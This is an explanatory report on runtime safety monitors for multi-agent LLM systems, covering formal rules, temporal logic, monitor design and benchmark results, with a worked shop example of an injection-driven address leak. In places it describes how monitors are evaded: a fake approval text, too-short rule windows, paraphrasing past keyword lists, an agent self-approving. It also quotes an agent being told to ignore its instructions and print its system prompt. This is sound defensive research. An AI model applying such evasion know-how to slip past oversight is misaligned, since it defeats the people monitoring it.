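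An experiment with AgenticRV shows how a monitor can fail when it lacks part of the history. The monitor enforced a rule that an agent may send out a report on an incident only after someone has approved that incident. In prepared runs with six unsafe and two safe requests, the complete system made no errors. When the monitor received the requests but not the approvals, the system blocked both safe requests. When the monitor received the approvals but not which incident each belonged to, it accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another, and one unsafe request went through. These monitors were conventional programs and the tests were very small, but a language-model judge would have the same problem because it can't take account of an approval it has never received.

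Wang and colleagues do not compare the progressive mode with running all 20 monitors, so it is unknown how often it misses something in practice. *AgentSoV* (2026), a paper on tracing faults in multi-agent systems, notes that no dedicated benchmark yet tests where to place monitors on a limited budget. Until there is such data, it seems sensible to keep a monitor always on if the harm it looks for is irreversible. For the shop, this means the disclosure monitor, since nobody can recall an email. Switching the hallucination monitor on and off is safer, because the shop can correct a wrong delivery date with a second message.

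### One general monitor or many specialists?

A simpler design gives every event to a single monitor with a broad prompt. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a monitor of this kind as a defence. After an agent acts, a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, gives each new message or tool call a suspicion score between 0 and 1, with a short justification. By default, the monitor blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. It has no access to the conversation so far or to its own earlier judgments.

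This monitor would have a good chance of stopping the email at e₈, because a list of home addresses sent to one person looks suspicious in any context. It would be much less likely to stop goal drift, because the email confirming the jacket return that nobody had started looks normal by itself. ORBIT also gives the judge blocking criteria written for the type of attack under test. This makes the judge's task easier than in live use, where the shop would not know in advance which attack to describe.

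Specialist monitors produce results that are easier to act on. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a single overall score doesn't show the reasons behind it or support a detailed diagnosis. The shop can't tell from a suspicion score of 0.8 whether to inspect an order or restrict an agent's access, but if the alert is for prompt injection, it can start with the data the agent has just read. ORBIT's justification provides some of this detail, but a program can read a risk type from a field more reliably than it can work one out from free text.

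Narrow prompts may also improve the verdicts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which gives advice on testing agents before release, suggests grading each dimension of a task with its own isolated judge. It also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't invent an answer. An "Unknown" option would also help live monitors, especially a specialist that starts in the middle of a run. TrinityGuard's paper describes only two verdicts, violation or no violation, so a judge has to choose one even without enough evidence.

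AgenticRV provides some evidence that specialists can complement each other. In one experiment, a first monitor checked whether an agent had obtained approval and saved a recent backup before changing a system. It also relied on a label to tell whether a report contained a secret. A second monitor read the reports themselves and checked where they were going, but knew nothing about approvals. A script then made 34 requests, of which six were unsafe:

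| Active monitors | Unsafe requests let through (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Approval monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The approval monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a report wrongly labeled as containing no secret. The report monitor missed one change without approval and one with an outdated approval. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* uses rules and requests chosen to show these differences, so the pair's perfect score does not indicate how well it would perform in live use. The experiment did not include a single monitor with access to all the same information, which might have done equally well.

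The main drawback of specialists is the number of judge calls. If 20 monitors each sent all ten events of the attack to a judge, a single customer request would lead to 200 calls, compared with ten for one general monitor. Monitors can reduce this number by ignoring events that do not concern them. The disclosure monitor, for example, can ignore every event except outgoing emails. The cost also need not rise as fast as the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, find that judging each criterion separately multiplies the requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less. They studied the grading of essays, chatbot replies and similar texts, which are usually shorter than the history of a multi-agent run.

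Specialists also produce duplicate alerts. The three alerts about the address list describe one incident and are not independent confirmations of it. The injection and propagation judges both read e₁, and by default all the judges run on the same model. If that model misinterprets the coordinator's request, both alerts may be wrong for the same reason.

Adding a judge from another company would help less than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language-model judges with decision models, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models repeated more than 85% of the decision models' most confident errors, whereas about half would have matched if the errors were independent. It is uncertain whether safety judgments show the same pattern, but a team that asks a second model to confirm its alerts should measure how often both models are wrong together.

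A single monitor can also create duplicates. If its judge is asked whether the run has violated φ, the correct answer is yes at e₈ and at every later event. If asked instead whether the current event violates φ, the judge should find a violation only at e₈. AgenticRV supports both questions because auditing requires a record of past violations, while gating requires a decision about the current request. For alerts, the shop could ask about the current event and keep the earlier violation in the run's record.

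### Limits of the released framework

TrinityGuard recommends actions but does not carry them out. If the injection alert recommends pausing the run, a person or another program has to pause it, and the email agent continues in the meantime. The intermediary can already intercept messages during tests, which is part of what blocking requires. To block actions during a run, the system would still have to hold each risky message or tool call until the judge answered, and decide what to do if no answer came.

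The paper's measurements come from prepared attacks and do not show how many violations the live monitors catch. Wang and colleagues label the software version 0.1.0 and "alpha", although they list all 20 monitors as implemented.

The design covers more platforms than the code does. According to the paper, the lowest layer can accommodate frameworks such as AG2 (also known as AutoGen), LangGraph and CrewAI. The README lists support only for AG2, in fixed workflows and group chats. The repository's file list also includes a wrapper for EvoAgentX, which generated the systems for the paper's tests. If the shop had built its agents in LangGraph, its developers would have to write the connecting layer before any monitor could read an event.

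## How is a safety predicate written, and what can it express?

TrinityGuard's monitors all give verdicts on safety predicates, but some predicates require a much wider view of the run than others. The table gives four examples for the shop.

| What the monitor needs | Predicate | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One event | No database query asks for more than one customer's address | e₄, the query for all addresses |
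| The current state | An email with personal data goes only to the customer concerned (φ) | e₈, once the monitor has looked up the recipient |
| The trace so far | No email leaves the shop within three events of a query that returned several customers' records | e₈, because of e₅ |
| The histories of several agents | The email agent sends an invoice only if it has received a positive ownership check from the database agent | An invoice sent on a correct guess |

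The predicate on queries is easy to check but crude, since it would also flag the query behind a legitimate monthly delivery report. φ depends on the customer table when the email goes out, because a customer may have changed addresses an hour earlier. The invoice predicate depends on what the email agent had received when it acted.

Some conditions apply to a set of traces rather than a single one, and computer scientists call these hyperproperties. For example, a stranger could ask the shop 5,000 questions and obtain one address each time, with nothing suspicious in any one trace. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) cites Stein and colleagues, who argue that judges reading one trace at a time must miss such failures, and who combine evidence from 10 to 600 traces to find them.

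### A written policy for a judge

The easiest way to write a predicate is in ordinary language. The shop could tell a judge, "Do not send a customer's personal data to anyone else." This covers cases that nobody has listed, such as an address hidden in the middle of a joke. But it doesn't specify whether an order number is personal data, or whether "anyone else" includes a customer's husband who is collecting the parcel. The judge has to decide each time, and its decisions may be inconsistent.

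How well a policy works also depends on the model that applies it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gave judges 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and instructions. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other from a tool's output, like the planted delivery note. A judge passed if it gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score. A model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) did no better than chance, at 50%. A 3-billion-parameter model reached 56% and a 7-billion-parameter model 97%. The pairs were prepared for the test and tested only whether a judge takes account of an instruction's source.

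### Explicit rules in AgentSpec

A developer can remove some of the ambiguity by stating exactly when a rule applies. AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced for this purpose, has three parts to each rule: a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The shop's rule for φ could look like this:

```
rule @hold_customer_mail
trigger send_email
check
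  contains_personal_data
  !recipient_is_data_subject
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the email agent is about to send an email, AgentSpec checks both conditions and, if both are true, asks the user whether to proceed. AgentSpec can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

A rule is a triple r = (η, P, E) of a triggering event, a set of conditions and a sequence of responses. Rule r is violated at step i if η occurs and p(u, τᵢ) is true for every p in P, where u is the user's request and τᵢ is the trace so far. The conditions together describe the danger, and the safety predicate is the negation of their conjunction. In the ordinary run, the email at s₅ contains personal data but goes to the right customer, so only one condition holds and the rule does nothing, whereas both conditions hold at e₈.

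Each condition is a function in ordinary code. It can use the trace, but to make it account for earlier events, developers have to write separate code for each application.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec by giving a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories because the agent had not written the bugs that the instructions called for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

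With a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 59% to 54%. In eight driving scenarios, the vehicle obeyed the law every time. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results show that AgentSpec can express these risks. They provide much less evidence about risks that nobody has described, which is the general weakness of fixed rule sets.

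The team also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write rules, which flagged 87% of the risky programs. The rules for the robot had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. The errors came from the rules' conditions. One rule protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Another prohibited all pouring, including watering a plant, because the requirement was only to avoid pouring with unsafe results.

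### Temporal logic and a small automaton

Temporal logic is a notation for conditions on the order of events. Its formulas combine atomic propositions, which are simple statements about one event, with operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next event"). Let *read* be true of an event that returns several customers' records, and *send* of a tool call that emails an address outside the shop. A ban on external email for k events after such a read is

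G(read → X¬send ∧ X²¬send ∧ … ∧ Xᵏ¬send),

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and Xᵏ means "k events later". An ordinary request satisfies the formula, because the query for order 4417 returns one customer's record and *read* stays false.

A monitor can check this with a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state as each event arrives. The state only has to record how many more events the ban will last. For k = 3 there are five states:

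| Current state | After *read* | After *send* | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no ban) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | violated | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | violated | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | violated | 2 |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Five events from the attack on the shop take the automaton from state 0 to a violation:

| Event | What happens | Proposition | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₄ | The database agent queries all addresses | neither | 0 |
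| e₅ | The database returns them | *read* | 3 |
| e₆ | The database agent sends the list to the coordinator | neither | 2 |
| e₇ | The coordinator tells the email agent to send it | neither | 1 |
| e₈ | The email agent calls the mail service | *send* | violated |

The monitor doesn't have to store the earlier events, because the state contains everything it needs from them. But whether the rule blocks the email depends on k. With k = 2, the state would have returned to 0 at e₇, and the email would have passed. Even with k = 3, one extra message before e₈ would have let the email through. The shop could instead extend the ban until a person approves the email, but this would delay more legitimate mail.

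The length of the window also depends on which events reach the monitor. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* points out that a bound in steps counts only the events that remain after filtering. If the shop's monitor received tool events but no messages, it would not count e₆ and e₇, and even k = 1 would catch the email. A developer who changes the filter to save computation therefore also changes the rule.

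Developers can use standard patterns instead of writing formulas by hand. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks the behaviour of agent skills, offers precedence (b only after a), response (a must lead to b) and absence (a never happens). It then translates each check into a logical problem for an automatic solver.

### What a finite trace can reveal

Once the automaton has reached "violated" at e₈, no later event can undo the violation. This makes the email ban a safety property in the technical sense. A property is a safety property if every infinite trace that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can make satisfy the property. In the attack, the events up to and including e₈ form a bad prefix.

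The property "the task is eventually completed" has no bad prefix. Even if a customer has waited an hour for an answer, the email may still go out in the next minute, so no finite trace proves that the task will never be completed. Properties that require something good to happen at some point are called liveness properties.

Monitors that run alongside a system therefore often use three verdicts: true, false and unknown. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), which checks multi-agent systems for conflicting reads and writes, attributes this scheme to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. In a system that runs indefinitely, the verdict on the email ban can only change from unknown to false, and the verdict on task completion can only change from unknown to true. The verdict on "every question eventually gets an answer" stays unknown forever, because a late answer and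 a new question are both always possible, so a monitor for it would never report anything.

The shop can make such a requirement checkable by adding a deadline. "Every question gets an answer within ten minutes" has a bad prefix, which ends when ten minutes pass without an answer. The shop can instead check the requirement at the end of each request. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against written procedures, sets conditions on the call that ends an interaction. With such a condition, the coordinator could close a request only after the customer's email had gone out. This prevents a false claim of completion, but it can't make the agents complete the task.

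### What a monitor can prevent

A monitor can detect a violation by recognising a bad prefix, but to prevent one it has to recognise and block the action that would complete the prefix. According to Ray, a gate that checks each irreversible action in advance and never interferes with a compliant run can enforce exactly those safety properties whose good prefixes it can recognise. This builds on Schneider's older result about monitors for ordinary programs.

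Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop a run in which the confirmation would have followed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid this problem, but the confirmation would then in effect come first. The shop could adopt that order as its rule, "no refund before a confirmation", which is a safety property.

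A gate's memory limits what it can recognise. The rule "refund each customer at most €200 a day" needs a running total for every customer, which an automaton with a few fixed states can't store. Ray proves that for some rules that keep such totals or withdraw permission after a certain event, a program can still determine in advance whether the rule could ever block anything. No program can determine this for every rule in a language with two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero, so a developer using such a language would have no general way to find rules that never take effect.

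A correct rule must also be enforced correctly. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* proves that a gate prevents all violations if every action passes through it, it checks and releases actions one at a time, it rejects every unsafe action, and actions are blocked if it fails. Handling actions one at a time matters when agents act concurrently. If two agents each request a €150 refund for the same customer and the gate checks both requests before releasing either, both pass and the customer receives €300, even if that exceeds the refund limit.

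A blocked attempt should also not change the state of the gate's automaton. If the shop blocks the email at e₈ and the automaton still moves to "violated", it will reject every later email, including harmless ones.

### Agentproof's 15 policies

Many practical rules seem to be safety properties. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 policies for agent workflows in *Agentproof* and found that all of them fit the safety fragment of temporal logic, in which every violation has a bad prefix, a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can repair. The policies range from "never drop a database table" to "anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it". Agentproof offers seven forms of rule and compiles each into an automaton. A rule that requires b within k steps of a needs k + 2 states.

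The researchers acknowledge that the same team designed the language and wrote the policies, so requirements the language couldn't express were unlikely to come up. They also chose policies that would use all seven forms. They did draw on outside sources, including European data protection law and a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications, which partly reduces this bias.

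The count also depends on how Agentproof reinterprets five of the policies, which have the form a → F b, where F means "eventually". In standard temporal logic this is a liveness property, but Agentproof's automaton reports a violation only if a happens a second time before b. Its rule that a deployment must lead to an approval therefore allows a single deployment that is never approved, or is approved only afterwards. None of the seven forms directly expresses the shop's email ban, which is a safety property. The finding supports the view that safety properties cover many useful rules, but it doesn't show that Agentproof's language is sufficient to express them.

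### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tests temporal rules on runs recorded by other researchers. It uses a richer logic with variables and time limits, so a rule can require that a particular order was approved within the last 24 hours. All five of its general rules require an earlier approval for a risky action, such as a deletion or a payment.

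The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on one model in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. On STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine several innocent-looking tool calls, they flagged 71.8%. Three independently developed checking programs gave identical results on STAC, so an error in the checker probably doesn't explain the false alarms.

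Temporal logic can improve on single-event checks only if the trace contains the history that the formula mentions. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so the rule "every payment needs an earlier approval" flagged every payment as a violation. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate users also make payments, the rules flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of harmless runs.

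That history must also be trustworthy. Rules that checked where data came from distinguished attacks from harmless runs better than rules without this check. But an attacker who planted a single line of text could defeat a simple version of the check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the data to the specific lookup that produced it, which reduced neither detection nor precision.

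### What one agent knows about another

Ordinary temporal logic treats a trace as a single sequence, but the agents in a multi-agent system don't all have the same information at the same time. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, adds an operator for this. The formula @A(ψ) means that ψ holds at the latest event of agent A that could have influenced the agent now making a decision. The shop's invoice rule could be

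@database(check ≠ failed S check = passed) ∧ @database.order = order,

where S means "since". In words, the database agent's ownership check has passed and, as far as the email agent can know, has not failed since. The second part makes sure that the check concerns the order on the invoice.

Bollig's example is a team of coding agents. A test agent reports that a new version of a program has passed, then runs another test and finds a fault. While the second report is still on its way, the merging agent decides to merge the new version. The formula is true at that moment because the latest result available to the merging agent is a pass. A monitor that sorted all events by sending time would find the fault and block the merge.

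The better answer depends on the purpose. The shop's developers would want the monitor with the complete record to keep faulty code out. They would need Bollig's formula to determine whether the merging agent broke its instructions, because the agent could not have known about the fault. Bollig proves that each agent can compute the formula's value from information attached to the messages it receives, so no central monitor is needed.

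### Combining several kinds of monitor

Temporal logic alone cannot express some conditions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false positives over a moving window. Checking this limit takes arithmetic, but basic temporal logic has only true and false values. Another example is a ban on any chain of open connections through which a customer list could reach a competitor's server. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) shows that no single formula of the first-order temporal logic it uses can express this ban for networks of every size. For a known, fixed network, a developer could list all the chains, but the list would be out of date as soon as an agent opened a new connection.

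They therefore divide each policy into three aspects and use a separate monitor for each. The spatial monitor checks where things are and where data could travel. The temporal monitor checks order and deadlines, and the semantic monitor checks what a text says. A simulated agent that plans medical evacuations served as the main test, with nine attacks and nine harmless runs:

| Active monitors | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Harmless runs blocked (of 9) |
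|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 7 | 0 |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal and semantic | 4 | 0 |
| Spatial and semantic | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Rule that checks each call separately | 6 | 3 |

In one attack, an aircraft receives a protective medical marking, someone adds ammunition to the cargo description, and the aircraft then crosses the front line. Each step is allowed on its own. To block the crossing, the system needs the aircraft's position, a record of the marking and a way to interpret the cargo description.

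All three monitors together stopped every attack when a suspected violation was enough to block an action, but one attack succeeded when the system required a definite violation. In a larger test, with 400 randomly varied scenarios for each of two military settings, the three monitors together again made no errors, while the best pair missed 28% of attacks. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and the random scenarios vary the same seven patterns. The tests show that the three monitors catch different things, but they don't predict the detection rate for attacks designed by someone else.

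AgenticRV lets each monitor use any method. In one experiment, the approval monitor checked a temporal formula that accepted an approval from the last six steps and a backup from the last three, while the report monitor was a short program. AgenticRV translates each monitor's verdict into permit, reject, inconclusive or error and combines only these translated verdicts, so a developer can replace one monitor without rewriting the others.

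*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* also gives a test for whether a monitor has enough information. Let obs(τ) be the part of trace τ that reaches the monitor and b(τ) the correct verdict. An exact monitor is possible only if

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

for all traces τ and τ′ that can occur. If two traces look the same to the monitor but require different verdicts, it must be wrong about one of them, whatever method it uses. For example, a monitor that receives the text of the shop's emails but not the recipients can't check φ.

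### Where the truth values come from

The automaton for the email ban processes the propositions it receives without error, but something else has to determine whether *read* and *send* are true. Code can compare the recipient's domain with the shop's and count the rows of a query result, but free text, such as a customer list rewritten as a paragraph, again needs a judge. *MENTOR* uses a language model to label such text before applying its formal rules. TemporalGuard, which *SoK* describes, likewise converts messages into atomic propositions before checking any formula.

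Labelling data in advance does not stop every attack. In one version of the evacuation test, Kekatos and colleagues removed the semantic monitor but gave the other two monitors correct labels for all existing records. Three of the nine attacks still succeeded. One involved a supposedly anonymised summary that still identified patients, and nobody could have labelled that summary before the agent wrote it. The complete system's semantic monitor was only a fixed list of words, and the researchers note that an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing.

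A judge would handle paraphrases better, but its own errors carry over into the verdict. If a judge recognises 90% of customer lists, *read* is false for the other 10%, and the automaton stays in state 0 while the email goes out. If *send* also depended on a judge with 90% recall, and the errors were independent, the rule would catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of violations.

Ray measured how well 23 judges distinguished 35 malicious instructions from 97 harmless ones. Given one of each at random, the judges rated the malicious one as riskier in 66–86% of cases, depending on the model. With one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, a threshold intended to miss at most 10% of malicious instructions blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The sample was small, and the instructions were short and lacked context, which made the task harder than judging a full trace. In a test of 11 judges, Ray also added a short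 text claiming that an administrator had already given approval. At a fixed threshold, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them.

Propositions that look factual can be wrong too. In the study of recorded attacks, the program that searched for approvals matched the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", in the names of unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% without any change to the formulas. In the evacuation test, the agent could grant itself the approval that a rule required. The temporal monitor accepted these approvals until the researchers made the record show who had given each one.

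The formula may also fail to express what its author meant. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that its system, Agent-C, achieved 100% conformance of agents' actions to its formal rules on several benchmarks, and that language models can write these rules from ordinary policies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a benchmark in which only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Newer models may do better, but the same risk applies to systems such as QuadSentinel that turn written policies into logical rules. If the shop's policy says that customers must consent before it shares their data, a translator might write "no sharing before consent". Once a customer had agreed to let the shop give a courier their address, the rule would allow the shop to share their data with any later recipient.

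## How does a team of monitors check compiled rules, and how well does it work?

QuadSentinel, which researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba Group published in December 2025, translates written policies into logical rules and uses them to block unsafe messages and tool calls. It divides every check among four components, whereas TrinityGuard assigns one monitor to each risk. The state tracker establishes the relevant facts, the threat watcher rates how suspicious each agent's behaviour has been, the policy verifier tests the rules, and the referee allows or denies the message or tool call before it takes effect.

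### From policy text to rules

The translation takes place before the agents start work, so it does not delay them. A language model, GPT-4o in the tests, splits the policy into single statements and turns each one into predicates and a rule. In *QuadSentinel*, a predicate is an elementary fact, like *read* and *send* in the shop's email ban, and a rule is the condition that has to hold. The main example is the policy "Do not publish sensitive info", which gives two predicates and one rule:

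- p₁ = sensitive_info (the content is sensitive)
- p₂ = publish_content (the action makes content public)
- r = ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂)

Rules can combine predicates with "and", "or" and "not", but they have no operators for time, so the shop could not directly write "no external email within three events of a bulk read". It would need a predicate such as "an agent recently read a customer list", which the state tracker would have to keep up to date.

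QuadSentinel then builds two indexes. The first stores each predicate's description as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The second is a graph that links each tool to the rules that govern it, and each rule to its predicates. In this example, it links the tool *publish* to r, and r to p₁ and p₂. Experts can optionally correct the rules before use.

### One tool call, step by step

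Suppose an agent requests publish(API_KEY), which would put a secret access code into a public repository. QuadSentinel holds the call while its four components work.

The state tracker first chooses which predicates to update, because asking a language model about all of them at every event would be slow. The candidates are

C = S ∪ M,

where S contains the k predicates closest in meaning to the event and M, the must-check set, contains every predicate that the graph links to the requested tool. In the tests k was 5, about 10% of the predicates, so there were roughly 50 in total. Suppose the search by meaning returns publish_content and four irrelevant predicates but misses sensitive_info, because the bare name of a key has little in common with that predicate's description. M contains both predicates of rule r, so C has six members and includes sensitive_info after all. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller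 and cheaper model, then decides whether each of the six is true. The other 44 keep their old values. The result is a set of true predicates, Γ = {sensitive_info, publish_content}.

The threat watcher updates a score τ between 0 and 1 for the agent that made the request:

τ_new = α · τ_old + (1 − α) · risk.

The number α determines how slowly the score changes. With α = 0.8, an old score of 0.10 and a risk of 0.90 for this call, the new score is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26. If the next event had a risk of 0, the score would fall to about 0.21. A higher score makes the state tracker check more predicates and the referee apply a stricter standard. The researchers tested a cruder version, in which threat levels are whole numbers from 0 to 4 and the prompt tells a language model to raise the level by one, lower it by one or leave it alone. An agent at level 0 would therefore move only to level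 1, however damaging the leak.

The policy verifier tests whether the facts in Γ guarantee each relevant rule r, written as the sequent Γ ⊢ r. Since both predicates are true, r becomes ¬(true ∧ true), which is false, and the check fails. The verifier reports the broken rule and a witness, the smallest set of facts that explains the failure. Here the witness is {sensitive_info, publish_content}. If the tracker had also found that the agent was writing to a log, that fact would be in Γ but not in the witness. Someone who later audits the denial can see from the witness which facts to question.

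The verifier treats any predicate outside Γ as false. Otherwise, it could not approve publishing a harmless page, because nothing in Γ would prove that the page was not sensitive. But this also means the verifier treats a secret as not sensitive if the tracker fails to recognise it.

Finally, the referee reads the tool call, the broken rule, the witness and the threat level. GPT-4o-mini makes the first ruling. If it denies the call, the larger GPT-4o reviews the denial. When both deny publish(API_KEY), the agent receives a short explanation and can try again without the key.

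### Messages and overruled rules

Messages between agents go through the same steps before delivery but have their own set of rules. In one of the paper's cases, a compromised agent tells a teammate to ignore its instructions and print its system prompt. The tracker marks the predicate prompt_injection as true, which violates a rule, so the teammate never receives the message. In the shop, a suitable rule could stop the database agent's report at e₆, two events before the email with the address list.

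The referee can allow an action even when a rule fails. In another case, a user asks for a summary about illegal online markets and the agent starts a web search. The tracker wrongly records that the agent is engaging in illegal activity, so a rule fails, but the referee allows the search because the agent is only reading about the markets, not trading on them. QuadSentinel allows an event whenever no rule fails, so the referee can correct false alarms but cannot catch a violation that the tracker missed. The final ruling is still a language model's judgment, and although the logic makes that judgment easier to inspect, it does not prove that an action is safe.

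### Two earlier guards

The researchers compare QuadSentinel with GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, which each protect a single agent. GuardAgent (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) writes a new program for each check. A language model reads the safety request and the agent's log, makes a plan, turns the plan into code and runs it. In one example, a nurse asked a question that required a diagnosis database closed to nurses. A model that only read the policy added this database to the nurse's permitted list, but GuardAgent's code compared the required databases with the permitted ones and refused access.

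On 316 such access requests, with GPT-4 as the model, GuardAgent gave the correct verdict in 98.7% of cases and the simpler guard in 97.5%. The gap was much larger when Xiang and colleagues also required the guard to name everything the user was not allowed to see. GuardAgent did so for 97.5% of the forbidden requests and the simpler guard for 67.9%. Code therefore helped mostly with explaining the verdict, but GuardAgent had to write and run a program for each request.

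ShieldAgent translates policies in advance, as QuadSentinel does, but into temporal logic. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, group the rules by action, so a request to delete data brings up only rules about deletion. Each rule also has a learned weight θ, because the translation may have produced some rules that are wrong or unimportant. A situation's probability is proportional to exp(Σθ), where the sum covers the rules that the situation satisfies. ShieldAgent compares the probability with the action to the probability without it and allows the action only if

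P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε.

Suppose the only options are publishing the key or not, and publishing would break the only relevant rule, which has a weight of 2. Publishing then scores e⁰ = 1 and not publishing scores e² ≈ 7.4, which gives probabilities of 12% and 88%. The difference of −0.76 is below ε = −0.1, so ShieldAgent blocks the call. It would have allowed the call if the rule's weight were very small, whereas QuadSentinel sends every failed rule to the referee. ShieldAgent also examines only tool calls, according to *QuadSentinel*, so it could not block the compromised agent's message and could intervene only when the teammate acted on it.

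Chen and colleagues' test of ShieldAgent with a working web agent shows how much accuracy on recorded runs can overstate a guard's benefit. ShieldAgent was 90–92% accurate on recorded runs. In the test with the working agent, it checked each step and gave the agent feedback. Among the tasks the agent completed on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share that complied with every policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. On a maps site, it rose from 67.9% to 80.5%. The gains are substantial, but about half of the completed GitLab tasks still broke a policy. The tests of QuadSentinel measured its decisions to block or allow and did not include a comparable figure for compliance.

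### Results on two benchmarks

Both benchmarks consist of prepared tasks. In ST-WebAgentBench (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a web agent uses business software while following policies such as asking before it deletes a customer's record. The QuadSentinel evaluation used a version with 256 tasks, a subset of which was assessed by hand. The protected agent, AWM, works alone, so this benchmark does not test communication between agents.

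AgentHarm gives agents openly malicious requests, along with harmless requests on the same topics. For example, one harmful task is to find a forger and order a fake passport by email, and its harmless counterpart is to report a lost passport to a consulate (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). The tools are simulated. In this test, QuadSentinel protected Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, and enforced Reddit's user rules. The danger comes from the user's request rather than from one agent attacking another, so this benchmark does not directly test the message checks either.

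The table gives each guard's accuracy (the share of all cases it classified correctly) and false positive rate (FPR). The simplest guard puts the policies into the agent's own prompt.

| Guard | Model | ST-WebAgentBench: accuracy | FPR | AgentHarm: accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuadSentinel | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 93.6% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 2.3% |
| Policies in the prompt | GPT-4o | 77.9% | 24.2% | 88.6% | 5.2% |
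| ShieldAgent | GPT-4o | 91.1% | 4.4% | 86.9% | 3.9% |
| GuardAgent | GPT-4o | 84.0% | 6.6% | 78.4% | 4.1% |
| QuadSentinel | Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 3.2% | 86.4% | 15.9% |
| Policies in the prompt | Qwen3-235B | 88.5% | 10.2% | 83.0% | 20.5% |

QuadSentinel has the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, but the comparison with ShieldAgent and GuardAgent is weak. The accuracies and false positive rates for these two guards are identical to those Chen and colleagues had published, so the QuadSentinel paper apparently reuses them instead of reporting new runs on its own cases. Chen and colleagues used a different selection of tasks, 234 from ST-WebAgentBench and 110 from AgentHarm, and their AgentHarm runs were of a language model on its own, not Magentic-One. According to a caption in their paper, the AgentHarm figures were also "slightly perturbed", by 0.1 points, which is a strange change to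 make to measurements but too small to matter.

The comparison with policies in the prompt is fairer because the researchers ran both guards on the same agents. With GPT-4o on ST-WebAgentBench, QuadSentinel reduced the false positive rate from 24.2% to 3.4%. The improvement on AgentHarm was much smaller. Recall rose from 82.4% to 85.2%, and the false positive rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. Many models refuse openly malicious requests without a guard, and the researchers counted these refusals as blocks, so some of QuadSentinel's recall may come from the agents themselves.

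### How certain are the AgentHarm figures?

The AgentHarm results for QuadSentinel with GPT-4o match a test with 88 unsafe and 88 safe cases, in which it blocked 75 of the unsafe cases and 2 of the safe ones:

- recall = 75 / 88 = 85.2%
- false positive rate = 2 / 88 = 2.3%
- precision = 75 / (75 + 2) = 97.4%
- accuracy = (75 + 86) / 176 = 91.5%

Twice as many cases would give the same percentages, with 150 of 176 unsafe cases and 4 of 176 safe cases blocked. Some other results, such as one system variant's false positive rate of 7.4%, fit only the larger numbers, so the test may have had 352 cases in all.

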